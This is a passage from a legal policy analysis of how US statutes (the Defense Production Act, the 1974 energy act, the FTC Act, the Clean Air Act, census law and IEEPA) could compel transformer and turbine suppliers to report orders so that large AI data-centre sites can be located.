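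LawAI also cited President George H. W. Bush's objection to using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime. In *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992*, Bush (1992) said that compelling American businesses to supply data for a new government database would "intrude inappropriately in peacetime" into the lives of their owners and workers. He told agencies to collect the data on a voluntary basis unless the President specifically approved compulsion. When he signed that year's defense authorization law, Bush also called a separate power to collect industrial data "overbroad".

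These statements are weak evidence against the 2024 rule. Bush said that section 705 permitted subpoenas, inspections and compulsory reports for the database, but he chose not to use them. He also left agencies free to use section 705 for other programs. His statement does not bind later Presidents, though it is a useful warning that a President might see such a rule as politically damaging.

The industry comments were milder than the public criticism. SIIA did not dispute BIS's authority. It asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, questions limited to what national defense required, and a safer channel than email. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, welcomed collecting data about the AI industry but objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained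 with less of it can be more dangerous than one trained with more. It wanted BIS to use thresholds based on performance.

### How a rule for equipment makers would compare

A rule for equipment makers would be much easier to defend against the production objection. Transformers are tangible and scarce. Mehra lists energy production among the Act's proper subjects, and NTU concedes that energy security is "definitely related" to national security. BIS could ask transformer makers about backlogs and import dependence even under Ball and Frazier's narrow reading, because both are supply chain weaknesses.

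The emergency objection would be weaker still. In *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), the White House relied on the national energy emergency that the President declared in January 2025 and described the country's capacity to produce large-scale grid infrastructure as "dangerously limited". The finding that transformers are essential to the national defense also covers high-voltage circuit breakers, part of the switchgear that AI sites buy. If Congress passed H.R. 7688, BIS could still justify the rule by citing the Title I priority power, but only while the energy emergency or another qualifying emergency remained in force.

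Justifying the rule by the same shortage would make it harder to keep permanently. BIS could reasonably monitor transformer orders while utilities wait years for deliveries. If factories caught up with demand, the reason for the reports would disappear, even if AI companies were still building new sites. A government that wants to track AI sites for decades should not rely on a shortage to justify the reports.

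Other objections would be stronger against a rule for suppliers, because the reports would mainly be about the suppliers' customers. Under the 2024 proposal, each firm would have reported its own activities. A transformer maker knows what it sold and where it sent the goods, but it may not know who will run the computers or whether they will train AI models. It would have to guess, leave the answer blank or ask the buyer. Its customers might never learn of a mistake, because BIS would keep the report confidential.

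Suppliers could also ask why BIS did not question the AI companies instead. The 2024 proposal would have required reports directly from cluster owners, and from at most 15 companies, so it looks like the less burdensome way to find clusters. BIS could reasonably answer that owners would have had to report a planned cluster only six months ahead, whereas suppliers receive orders years before delivery. Supplier reports would also independently check what the owners said, and could reveal an owner that had failed to report. These answers would persuade a court only if BIS could explain why it needs to find AI sites early to administer the DPA.

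SIIA's worries about data security would be greater too. A collection of equipment orders would show where the country's largest AI sites are and which hard-to-replace transformers they depend on. That information would help anyone planning sabotage, so emailing the reports would be a bad idea.

### Drafting a trigger based on transformer capacity

BIS would have to replace its computing thresholds with a quantity that a transformer maker can measure, most obviously the total transformer capacity that the maker sells for one site. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and in a data centre a transformer's MVA rating is close to the number of megawatts it can deliver.

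Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the 2024 threshold. If each chip accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site needs roughly 150 megawatts. A site whose chips perform three times as many operations per watt would need roughly 50 megawatts, and would order about 100 MVA of transformers if it bought a complete spare set.

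With 100 MVA as an illustrative figure, the rule might say:

1. Any company in the United States that makes, imports or sells large transformers must report a site once its orders and paid reservations for that site reach 100 MVA within 24 months.
2. Only transformers connected to lines of at least 69 kilovolts count. Power often passes through several smaller transformers inside a site, and counting those would inflate the total.
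3. The report gives the buyer, delivery location, rating and dates, and the intended use if the seller knows it.
4. Reports are due quarterly, and the duty expires after three years unless BIS finds that the shortage continues.

The rule would cover orders A and B if they were large enough. For order C, the importer or the Korean manufacturer's American sales subsidiary would have to report. Order D is for gas turbines, which would need a separate trigger in megawatts of generating capacity. Orders E and F are European sales, and BIS has no practical way to require reports on them.

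| Case | Would a supplier report it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI site buys three 60 MVA transformers from one maker | Yes, the total is 180 MVA | Site found |
| The same site buys one from each of three makers | No, each sells only 60 MVA | Site missed |
| A utility buys 20 transformers for stock and later installs three at an AI site | No, the order names no site | Site missed |
| A cryptocurrency mine converts to AI and keeps its transformers | No, there is no new order | Site missed |
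| An aluminium smelter buys four 100 MVA transformers | Yes, the total is 400 MVA | False alarm |

BIS could deal with split orders by requiring a report on every transformer of 50 MVA or more and adding up the totals itself. Suppliers would then no longer have to keep a running total for each site. For transformers bought for stock, BIS would have to require the utility to report where it installed them. A rule based on new equipment would still not reveal the converted mine.

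BIS would also have to lower the 100 MVA figure regularly to keep finding clusters of 10^20 operations per second, because as chips become more efficient, a site can do more computing with the same power supply. The Center for Data Innovation's criticism would apply even more strongly to this trigger, since transformer capacity is a rough guide to computing power, which is itself a rough guide to risk. The trigger could help a government locate large sites, but not identify which of them was training a dangerous model.

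The smelter is a false alarm only if the purpose is to find AI sites. An agency managing a transformer shortage would want to know about every large buyer and would have little reason to single out AI companies. A rule covering all large orders would therefore be easier to defend under section 705 than one limited to AI, even though it would collect many reports useless for tracking AI. BIS could omit the question about intended use and identify the AI sites later by comparing delivery addresses with building permits. But if its internal documents showed that it had planned this from the start, suppliers could argue that the shortage was a pretext.

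## US energy, competition, environmental and statistical laws that reach domestic sales

Besides the Defense Production Act, four US laws let agencies question companies about domestic sales, even when there is no emergency and the company has no foreign owner. These laws are permanent, whereas most of the Defense Production Act may lapse on December 11, and rules issued under them would not depend on a continuing transformer shortage. But Congress wrote each law for a particular purpose, such as energy policy or clean air, and that purpose limits what an agency can ask a transformer maker and how it can use the answers.

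### Energy reports under the 1974 Act

Congress passed the Federal Energy Administration Act in 1974, soon after the Arab oil embargo. Section 13 (15 U.S.C. § 772) requires anyone who owns or operates business premises and is "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption" to provide the "periodic reports, records, documents, and other data" that the agency prescribes by regulation or order. The agency can also send questionnaires, inspect premises, copy records and issue subpoenas, which a federal district court can enforce through contempt. The Energy Department inherited these powers in 1977, and its statistical agency, EIA, normally exercises them. A company that refuses to report risks civil penalties, now more than $10,000 a day, and a criminal fine if the refusal is willful.

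Because section 13 refers to "periodic reports," EIA can plainly require regular reports from anyone the section covers. This avoids the main objection to BIS's 2024 proposal, which was that its reporting duty had no end date. It is less clear whether section 13 covers a company that makes electrical equipment but sells no energy.

On a narrow reading, only companies that produce or deliver fuel or power are engaged in energy supply. Parts of section 13 suggest that Congress was thinking mainly of the oil industry. Inspectors may sample "any stock of fuels", for example, and the agency must avoid overburdening small petroleum distributors. On a broad reading, "any phase" includes making the machines needed to supply power. EIA has used the broad reading for decades in its surveys of solar equipment makers.

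EIA could not require a transformer factory to list its customers by treating the factory as a major energy consumer, because a customer list contains no information about the factory's own electricity use. EIA already surveys manufacturers as major energy consumers, and EIA (2026) has proposed an annual version of that survey, Form EIA-847, but the form concerns the energy that factories themselves use.

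The data must also relate to the purposes of the Act and be "necessary or appropriate" to the agency's functions. Section 5 of the *Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974* sets out those functions, which include assessing whether energy resources will meet future demand. Orders for turbines and transformers are directly relevant to that assessment because they show how much generating capacity is coming and where large new loads will connect. EIA could reasonably ask whether a site is a data centre, since it forecasts demand by type of user. It would find it harder to justify asking whether the data centre will train AI models.

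### The survey of solar module makers

The best precedent for a duty on equipment suppliers is Form EIA-63B, which collected data on shipments of solar modules (panels). Reporting was mandatory under section 13(b), according to the instructions in EIA's *Photovoltaic Module Shipments Report (Monthly)*. Like gas turbine companies, module companies make equipment that others use to generate power. EIA also surveyed makers of solar thermal collectors and geothermal heat pumps until about 2010.

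The module survey was a standing reporting duty that began as an annual survey. From January 2017, EIA required some companies to report monthly. Those companies accounted for about 90% of US solar module activity, according to EIA's *Monthly Solar Photovoltaic Module Shipments Report* (2024). Each monthly report was due by the last business day of the following month, and EIA estimated it would take about two and a half hours. The survey covered imports and exports as well as domestic shipments, so it did not depend on where a company's factory was.

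The form revealed much less about customers than a government would need to find an AI site. EIA's *Annual Solar Photovoltaic Module Shipments Report* (2023) breaks down domestic shipments by market sector, end use and type, and by state where possible. These totals do not identify a buyer or a project. They also cover modules that have already shipped, whereas a turbine order may be for delivery years away. EIA would therefore need a new form to collect buyers, addresses and delivery dates, and it could not cite the module survey as proof of its authority to demand them.

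EIA has since dropped the survey. It suspended the monthly publication after December 2024 and proposed in August 2025 to end the form because its value was limited compared with the reporting burden, according to pv magazine's *EIA to cancel US solar module shipment report after review* (2025). The form no longer appears in EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026). EIA did not say that it lacked authority for the survey, so the survey remains a useful precedent, though apparently an untested one. Module makers seem never to have challenged it in court, so no judge has endorsed EIA's reading of "any phase of energy supply".

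If a court accepted that reading, gas turbines would be the easiest case because they generate power. Transformers and switchgear would come next because a utility cannot deliver electricity without them. Chillers would probably fall outside section 13, since making a machine that consumes electricity is not a phase of supplying it. EIA could still ask data centres, as major energy consumers, about their cooling plant. The heat pump survey slightly strengthens the case for covering chillers, although EIA treated heat pumps as a source of renewable heat.

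### Who could see the reports

The Act requires EIA to give company-specific data collected under section 13 to other federal agencies that request it for official use. EIA tells this to the utilities that fill in its annual Form EIA-861. In 1991 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that EIA had to give company data to the department's antitrust lawyers even though EIA had collected it for statistics. BIS or a security agency could make a similar request for a list of transformer orders.

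EIA can prevent this by collecting the data under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018. If EIA promises respondents that it will use their answers only for statistics, an official who knowingly discloses them for another purpose commits a felony. Voltgrid News reports that EIA would publish data from its proposed data-centre survey only in aggregate under this law. Making the same promise to transformer makers would probably win their cooperation, but it would also prevent EIA from sharing data on individual orders with a security agency.

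EIA would have to make this choice before sending out the form, because it could not withdraw the promise once companies had answered. The Energy Department may be able to keep EIA's statistical work separate, because the 1977 law that created the department lets the Secretary delegate information powers to EIA without giving them up. Another office in the department could then run a supplier reporting rule for operational purposes, while EIA kept its reputation as a neutral statistical agency.

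### Surveys of data centres

No EIA survey of data centres is compulsory yet. EIA ran its 2026 pilots under a general OMB approval that requires participation to be voluntary, as EIA explained to Senator Warren. It planned to finish a second round, in at least three more states, by September 30. The questions covered cooling systems and on-site generation as well as electricity use.

EIA could make its proposed annual survey, Form EIA-872, compulsory. Data centres are "major energy consumers" in the ordinary sense, and senators read the 1974 Act that way in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren. EIA expects each respondent to spend nearly nine hours a year on the survey. A campus of several buildings that share power and cooling would count as a data-centre facility, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*, 2026).

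On December 1, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act and sent it to the President, according to The White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). The bill is mainly about permits for infrastructure, but it would also make EIA add computing sites to Form EIA-861, which utilities file, 商傳媒 reports. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Capito, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Senate amendment, lists this subject as section 2114, on "computational load entities". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission, has also approved a proposal for utilities to register customers that use 50 megawatts or more.

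A separate House bill, the Data Center Oversight Act, would require data-centre operators to report their ownership and their energy and water use to EIA. It would cover both proposed and existing sites, and operators that failed to report could face fines of up to $1 million a day (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). None of these measures puts a duty on equipment makers. Together they weaken the case for imposing one, though supplier reports could still reveal unannounced sites and sites that generate their own power without ever applying to a utility.

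### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

EIA's attempt to survey cryptocurrency miners is the clearest example of how a compulsory energy survey can fail. On January 24, 2024, EIA asked OMB for emergency approval of Form EIA-862, the Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities Report, which would collect the locations and electricity use of companies' mines. EIA argued that a rising bitcoin price was encouraging more mining while cold weather strained the grid. OMB approved the request in two days, and EIA made the survey mandatory for 82 mining companies (Rowe, 2024).

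The trade association Texas Blockchain Council and Riot Platforms, which mines bitcoin in Rockdale, Texas, sued in federal court in Waco the day before the first answers were due. EIA tried to avoid a court order by promising not to enforce the survey before March 25 and not to share any answers it received in the meantime.

Judge Alan Albright found a promise insufficient because it did not bind the Energy Department or OMB and did nothing about the cost of completing the form. EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, while the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading" and barred all the defendants from collecting the survey data for 14 days.

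The main legal defect was the emergency approval. Albright found that EIA's facts "fall far short" of justifying it, so the decision to use the emergency procedure was probably arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. Albright wrote that this finding alone was enough to show that the plaintiffs were likely to win.

Albright's order does not analyse section 13, and it does not hold that miners fall outside that section or that EIA could never ask these questions. The Sierra Club argued that EIA already had authority to collect the information and needed the emergency approval only to collect it quickly. That is probably right, because a large bitcoin mine is a major energy consumer on any ordinary reading of that term.

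The parties settled on March 1, on terms that Baker McKenzie calls "very favorable" to the plaintiffs. EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had already received and to start again with an ordinary notice and a 60-day comment period if it still wanted the data. The government paid about $2,200 towards the plaintiffs' costs. Fortune (2024) quotes EIA as hoping to work with the miners to inform the public about their energy use.

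An agency that wanted reports from transformer makers could avoid EIA's mistake by using the ordinary clearance procedure. Judge Albright's treatment of costs is harder to avoid. He counted the cost of complying with an invalid survey as irreparable harm because companies usually cannot recover it from the government. An equipment maker in Texas could make the same argument against almost any reporting rule, although it would also have to show that the rule was probably unlawful. The agency would benefit from testing its form on a few manufacturers first, because finding delivery sites in old contracts could take far longer than officials expect.

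On February 11, 2026, EIA again asked OMB for emergency clearance, in this case to collect data on backup generators, according to comments filed by the Maine Attorney General (2026) and others. This time it cited several executive orders, including the President's declaration of a national energy emergency. Data centres own many of the country's large backup generators, so this collection could reveal more about AI sites than its title suggests.

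### Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, 15 U.S.C. 46(b), lets it demand reports from companies "engaged in or whose business affects commerce". Banks, some other lenders and certain common carriers are exempt, but equipment makers, importers, building contractors and AI companies are not. Using section 6(b) avoids the argument over whether chiller makers supply energy.

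The FTC can ask about a company's "business, conduct, practices, management, and relation to other corporations", which easily covers a list of customers and delivery sites. The reports may be "annual or special", so the FTC can require one every year. In the 1970s it ordered about 450 of the largest US manufacturers to file annual figures for each line of business. Many sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the program in 1978. That precedent supports requiring an annual list of transformer orders, but it gives little guidance on whether the FTC could require reports every quarter or every time an order arrives.

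The FTC has also used section 6(b) to study shortages. In November 2021 it ordered nine retailers, wholesalers and consumer goods producers, including Walmart, Amazon and Procter & Gamble, to explain how they were dealing with supply chain disruptions. With only nine recipients, the order stayed below the threshold for OMB clearance. An order to the main turbine makers might also stay below it, but an order on transformers could do so only by leaving out many of the companies that make or import them.

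The FTC needs a reason connected to its own work, and a good one would be that a few AI companies are reserving so much equipment that smaller rivals and utilities cannot buy any. To study that, the FTC would have to know who holds the reservations, how large they are and when the equipment will arrive. Such a study would follow naturally from the FTC's January 2024 orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which covered competition for the inputs that AI developers need. The delivery address would matter less, because a competition study depends more on who has the equipment than on where it is. If the FTC only wanted a map of AI sites, a supplier could object that the inquiry was unrelated to competition, though courts rarely accept such objections under the lenient *Morton Salt* test.

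Enforcement is slow because the FTC must first send a notice of default to a company that misses the deadline, and the company starts to owe a daily penalty of roughly $700 only after 30 more days. That penalty would have little effect on a turbine maker with a backlog worth tens of billions of dollars. The FTC can also have the government ask a federal court to order the company to comply, which would put more pressure on it.

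Section 6(f) of the FTC Act prevents the FTC from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The FTC can share such information with federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. It could therefore give a turbine maker's answers to investigators who suspected an export violation. It could not use this exception to give them to a planning office that wanted to know how quickly AI computing was growing, but it could publish a study with the companies' details removed.

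### Clean Air Act requests

Of the four laws, Section 114 of the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7414, comes closest to naming equipment suppliers. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require information from anyone who manufactures "emission control equipment or process equipment", the owner of any emission source, and anyone the agency believes "may have information necessary" for its purposes. The EPA can require reports "on a one-time, periodic or continuous basis", which would allow a rule requiring suppliers to report each order as it arrives.

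These words are less generous than they look, because the EPA can use them only to carry out the Clean Air Act. The Act does not define process equipment, but the term suggests machines used in an industrial process that may pollute. Each type of heavy electrical equipment has a different connection to air pollution:

- Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, and the EPA sets emission limits for new ones. A list of turbine deliveries would help it find sites that had installed turbines without the necessary permit.
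- Some switchgear contains sulfur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas that insulates the high-voltage parts.
- Large chillers contain refrigerants. A 2020 law on refrigerants that warm the climate extends section 114 to its own requirements.
- Large power transformers usually contain mineral oil and emit almost nothing in normal use.

The AI company xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre, by an environmental group's count, before the county health department issued an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025. With the turbine suppliers' delivery records, regulators could have counted the machines without relying on aerial photographs. A rule requiring turbine makers to report every delivery to a data centre would give regulators those records, and the EPA could defend it as a way of enforcing permit requirements.

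The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has used section 114 to require large manufacturers of electrical equipment, including switchgear makers, to report each year on the sulfur hexafluoride they buy, use and deliver inside their products. The reports do not list customers. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end the program for most industries, including this one, so the program is better evidence of the EPA's legal power to require reports than of its current interest in using that power.

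In 2023, some members of Congress urged the EPA to use section 114 to collect data from large computing operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Such a request would go to the operators, whose generators are emission sources, so it would not depend on the broader argument about process equipment.

A supplier that defied the EPA would face a maximum civil penalty that is now more than $120,000 a day, much larger than the penalty for defying the FTC. Section 114 protects trade secrets but makes emission data public, so the EPA might have to publish the number and type of turbines at a site if it used those figures to calculate emissions. The EPA can disclose trade secrets to other federal officials "concerned with carrying out" the Act, but that does not obviously include BIS or an intelligence agency, which would have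 to find another basis for getting the reports.

### Census Bureau surveys

The Census Bureau can require nearly any American business to answer its questions. Title 13 of the U.S. Code requires it to take a census of manufacturers and other businesses every five years, and section 182 allows surveys in between. The duty to answer covers the owners and officials of "any company, business, institution, establishment" or other organization, which includes transformer makers regardless of who owns them.

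The Census Bureau already collects the value of manufacturers' new and unfilled orders through its monthly survey of shipments, inventories and orders, although participation is voluntary. It has also run a compulsory survey of unfilled orders to check the monthly figures. Until the early 2010s it published separate reports on switchgear and on air-conditioning and refrigeration equipment. These surveys measure how busy an industry is and do not collect lists of customers.

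Adding that question to a compulsory survey could be difficult. Under section 225, the penalties for refusing to answer a survey between censuses apply only to questions of the "type and character" that the bureau has used in its full censuses. A question about the total value of unfilled transformer orders would probably qualify, but one about the buyer and address of each transformer probably would not unless the bureau first put something similar in a full census. The Commerce Secretary must also certify that the government or the public needs the information and cannot get it elsewhere.

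Even if the Census Bureau got the answers, it could not give them to a regulator. Section 9 forbids officials to use them "for any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which" companies supplied them. Only sworn staff may examine an individual report, and the bureau may not publish anything that identifies a company's data. BIS would have no access to the reports either, even though it belongs to the same department as the bureau.

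In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the St. Regis Paper Company had to give the FTC its own file copies of its census reports, which the FTC had demanded under section 6(b), because the law at the time protected only the copies held by the government. Congress amended section 9 the following year to protect companies' copies as well. The amendment does not protect the underlying business records, so an agency with its own authority can still ask a transformer maker for the contracts it used to prepare its census answers.

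### Orders A, B and C

The laws below are ranked from best to worst fit for a government that wants regular reports identifying particular sites. All three orders are for large power transformers, which affects the ranking.

| Law | Orders A and B | Order C | Regular reports | Use outside the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 energy act, section 13 | Probably covers the maker | Importer or Texas buyer | Yes | Federal agencies on request, unless EIA promises statistical use only |
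| FTC Act, section 6(b) | Covers the maker | Importer or US sales subsidiary | Yearly | Law enforcement only |
| Clean Air Act, section 114 | Weak link to emissions | Weak link to emissions | Yes | Officials carrying out the Act |
| Census law, title 13 | Covers the maker | Importer or US sales subsidiary | Yes, but for a narrow range of questions | Statistics only |

For order A, EIA could adopt a rule requiring transformer makers to report the buyer, rating, delivery site and date of every large order each quarter. The maker's best defence would be that it does not supply energy. If that defence succeeded, EIA could still question the buyer in Ohio, which is either a utility or a major energy consumer. The FTC would not face this argument about coverage, so section 6(b) is the safer choice for a single study. But the FTC would have to tie its questions to competition, and an annual report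 could be almost a year out of date when it arrived.

These laws treat Order B the same way, because none exempts an American factory with a foreign parent. An agency would still have trouble obtaining documents that only the parent holds, as BIS would under section 705.

Section 13 is unlikely to reach the South Korean manufacturer in order C if it has no premises in the United States. The module survey shows that EIA can ask about imported equipment, so a company that imports transformers to sell them would be in much the same position as the American manufacturer in order A. If the Texas buyer imported the transformers itself, EIA could ask it about them as a large consumer of electricity. The customs entry would also record the importer and the goods, but only when the transformers arrived, perhaps years after the order.

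Section 114 would rank higher for equipment other than transformers. For gas turbines, it may be as good as section 13. The EPA could require a report on each delivery and would not have to show that the manufacturer supplies energy. For transformers, the EPA would have to argue that a delivery address helps it find a site's generators, even though it could ask the generator makers instead.

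## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act and foreign interests

Energy, competition and census laws apply to the American factory in order B in the same way whoever owns it, and they give an agency little power over the South Korean manufacturer in order C. Authority under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), by contrast, depends on such foreign connections. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to let the President control dealings with foreign countries and their nationals during an emergency, and it is now the legal basis for most American sanctions. LawAI reported in 2024 that it was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies that Presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act.

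### From an emergency to a reporting duty

Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a President who wants reports from equipment suppliers has to take three steps.

1. Declare an emergency. Section 1701 requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States.
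2. Use a power over transactions with a foreign interest. Section 1702(a)(1) lets the President investigate, regulate, block or prohibit dealings in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The person or the property must also be subject to US jurisdiction.
3. Require records and reports. Section 1702(a)(2) lets the President make "any person" keep a full record of such a transaction, give complete information about it under oath, and produce contracts, letters and other papers.

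The third step is well suited to order books. The President can require a report "before, during, or after" a transaction, so a supplier could be required to report a transformer order years before delivery. The power also extends to property in which a foreign national "has or has had" an interest, so the Texas buyer in order C could not refuse to answer just because it now owned the transformers. Contractors and importers are also persons, so an agency could question everyone in the chain of sale.

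The first step, declaring an emergency, is a greater obstacle. A President may use IEEPA powers only against the declared threat and must make a new declaration for a new one. The national energy emergency of January 2025 would help BIS defend a reporting rule under the Defense Production Act, but it would not be enough under IEEPA, because the President declared it without invoking that law and it mainly concerns a shortage of energy at home. An emergency that justified reports on AI sites would have to involve a foreign threat, such as foreign control of large computing centres in the United States or foreign equipment that a hostile government could sabotage, rather than just a wish to know where American companies are building.

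Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they may ask whether a measure deals with it. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down tariffs the President had imposed over drug trafficking, partly because it thought they put pressure on other governments without dealing with the trafficking itself. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds. A supplier could make a similar argument if the President declared an emergency over sabotaged transformers and the agency then asked who would train AI models at each site.

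An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, so a standing reporting duty would last only as long as each President kept renewing the emergency behind it. That could be decades, since the first IEEPA emergency, which President Carter declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force.

The statute does not let the President "regulate or prohibit" four things: personal communications that transfer nothing of value, humanitarian donations, informational materials such as films and publications, and ordinary travel. None of these exceptions obviously covers an electrical transformer. LawAI thought it unclear whether the weights of an AI model count as informational materials, but this would not affect a rule about switchgear.

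Penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act are much heavier than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, now more than $370,000 after inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $30 million transformer order, it could reach $60 million. Willful violations carry a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury Department's enforcement guidelines set far smaller penalties for reports that are merely late.

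A supplier that reports in good faith is immune from liability for doing so, which should defeat a customer's claim that the supplier broke a non-disclosure agreement. But IEEPA has no confidentiality clause like the one in section 705. The general law on trade secrets would still bar officials from publishing a supplier's order book without legal authority. An agency could share the order book with other departments more easily than under the census or competition laws, provided they used it to deal with the declared threat. The agency would ordinarily need OMB clearance before sending the form to suppliers.

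### How broad is "any interest"?

In its regulations, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs most sanctions programs, defines an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". It also treats a company's property as blocked if sanctioned persons together own at least half of the company, even if the company is American.

Courts have mostly accepted broad readings. In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the same words in an older statute to restrict what American travellers spent in Cuba. In 2002 the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, argued before a federal appeals court in Chicago that foreigners had no interest in its assets because an American corporation owned them. The court replied that an interest under IEEPA depends on who benefits from the property, not who holds legal title. In a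 2003 case about the Holy Land Foundation, the D.C. Circuit held that the interest need not be legally enforceable.

Both charity cases involved suspected funding of terrorism, which may have made the courts more deferential. But the government lost a 1992 Tenth Circuit case over a machinery sale. An Iraqi customer had paid Centrifugal Casting Machine Company, an American manufacturer, through a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller. After the United States froze Iraqi property in 1990, the government claimed that Iraq had an interest in the payment. The court disagreed because the bank owed the manufacturer the money regardless of any dispute over the sale. A foreign interest in an order therefore does not automatically extend to everything connected with it.

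#### Order C

Order C meets the test easily. The Korean manufacturer owns the transformers until it sells them, and section 1702 lists importation as a covered transaction. The President could require reports from the importer, the Texas buyer and any American sales subsidiary. The manufacturer itself would be hard to compel under either the Act or section 705 if it had no presence in the United States.

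The government would also have some leverage over an importer that refused to answer. In 2001 Congress added a power to block a transaction while an investigation is pending, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, so the importer's transformers could be held at the port. The President could also ban imports of certain transformers except under a licence that required reports. Treasury did something similar in 2012, when it reopened Burma to American investment under a general licence and large investors had to report to the State Department.

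#### Order B

Whether IEEPA reaches order B depends on whether the foreign parent's ownership gives it an interest in what the factory sells. Under ordinary company law, a parent owns shares in its subsidiary but not the subsidiary's assets, as the Supreme Court observed in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). The factory could argue that no foreigner has ever owned the transformers. The government would answer that IEEPA covers indirect interests and that the parent benefits from every sale.

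The government would probably win if the transformer factory were wholly foreign-owned and the emergency concerned foreign control of grid equipment, because the foreign parent company would be part of the threat. It would have a weaker case if the emergency concerned foreign AI developers, because the factory's foreign ownership would be unrelated to the threat. The parent's interest would be easier to prove if the parent had signed the sales contract or guaranteed the work.

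#### Order A

In order A, the seller is American-owned and the goods stay in the country, so any foreign interest would have to come from the buyer's side. If a foreign AI developer bought the transformers itself, the government could reach the order almost as easily as order C. If the developer rented the finished building from an American landlord, the government could still cite the developer's right to use the equipment, which is a weaker interest. If a utility owned the transformers and sold power to the site, the developer's connection to them would probably be too remote to count as an interest.

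It is harder to decide how much foreign investment should count as a foreign interest. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, for example, were among the initial backers of Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. Under OFAC's definition, a foreign fund that owns a large part of a site has an indirect interest in the site's equipment. But nearly every listed American company has some foreign shareholders, so if a single share were enough, the requirement would exclude almost nothing. An agency could make its rule easier to defend by setting a threshold, such as 25% ownership or the right to appoint a director. It would also have to collect this information from the buyer, because transformer makers usually don't know who owns their customers.

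The government might also rely on the words "has had", since an American transformer may contain steel that once belonged to a Japanese mill. But section 1702(a)(2) applies only when the President is exercising the powers in section 1702(a)(1), so the report must serve some legitimate control over a foreign interest. A court would be unlikely to hold that past ownership of the steel brings order A within the statute, because the same reasoning would cover most manufactured goods in the country.

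IEEPA could also cover order D, the sale of turbines to Malaysia, though export controls are the more usual way to regulate such a sale. It would not ordinarily cover orders E and F. But if an American company owned the German turbine factory in order F, the President could require that company to report what it knew about the sale.

### Emergencies over grid equipment

On May 1, 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13920, which restricted foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply the grid. According to WaterISAC's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Securing the United States Bulk Power* (2020), the order applied to equipment from suppliers that a foreign adversary owned, controlled, directed or had jurisdiction over. It banned buying, importing, transferring or installing such equipment if the Energy Secretary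 found that the transaction posed an undue risk.

The order covered "items used in bulk-power substations, control rooms, or power generating stations", according to Troutman Pepper's *Executive Summary of Executive Order 13920*. Chemical Facility Security News (2020) remarked on the length of its equipment list, which included substation transformers, generation turbines and high-voltage circuit breakers but not chillers. The order covered transmission lines of 69 kilovolts or more but excluded local distribution. A substation serving only one AI campus probably would not have counted, because the wider transmission network can operate without it. The order might therefore have covered a transformer at a utility's substation but not an identical one on the campus.

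The White House's *Executive Order Securing United States Bulk Power System* also read "any interest" broadly, to include "an interest in a contract for the provision of the equipment". This wording would help the government with order B if the foreign parent had signed the contract. The Energy Secretary could use any IEEPA power needed to carry out the executive order, including the power to require reports.

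In December 2020 the Energy Department used these powers to bar utilities that supply critical defense facilities from buying certain Chinese equipment, and to require them to certify compliance. President Biden suspended Executive Order 13920 on his first day in office, January 20, 2021. The department revoked its December order in April, and the emergency lapsed on May 1 because Biden did not renew it. A reporting duty under IEEPA can therefore end quickly when a new President takes office.

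In 2026 President Trump declared a new emergency in Executive Order 14420. He found that the "foreign supply of bulk-power system electric equipment" was itself a threat, according to Security Affairs' *Trump Targets Foreign Technology in New U.S. Power Grid Security Order*. That finding is not limited to foreign adversaries, so it gives the government a better basis for asking about transformers from South Korea, a US ally. The finding is a less certain basis for order B, because a foreign-owned factory in the United States may not count as foreign supply.

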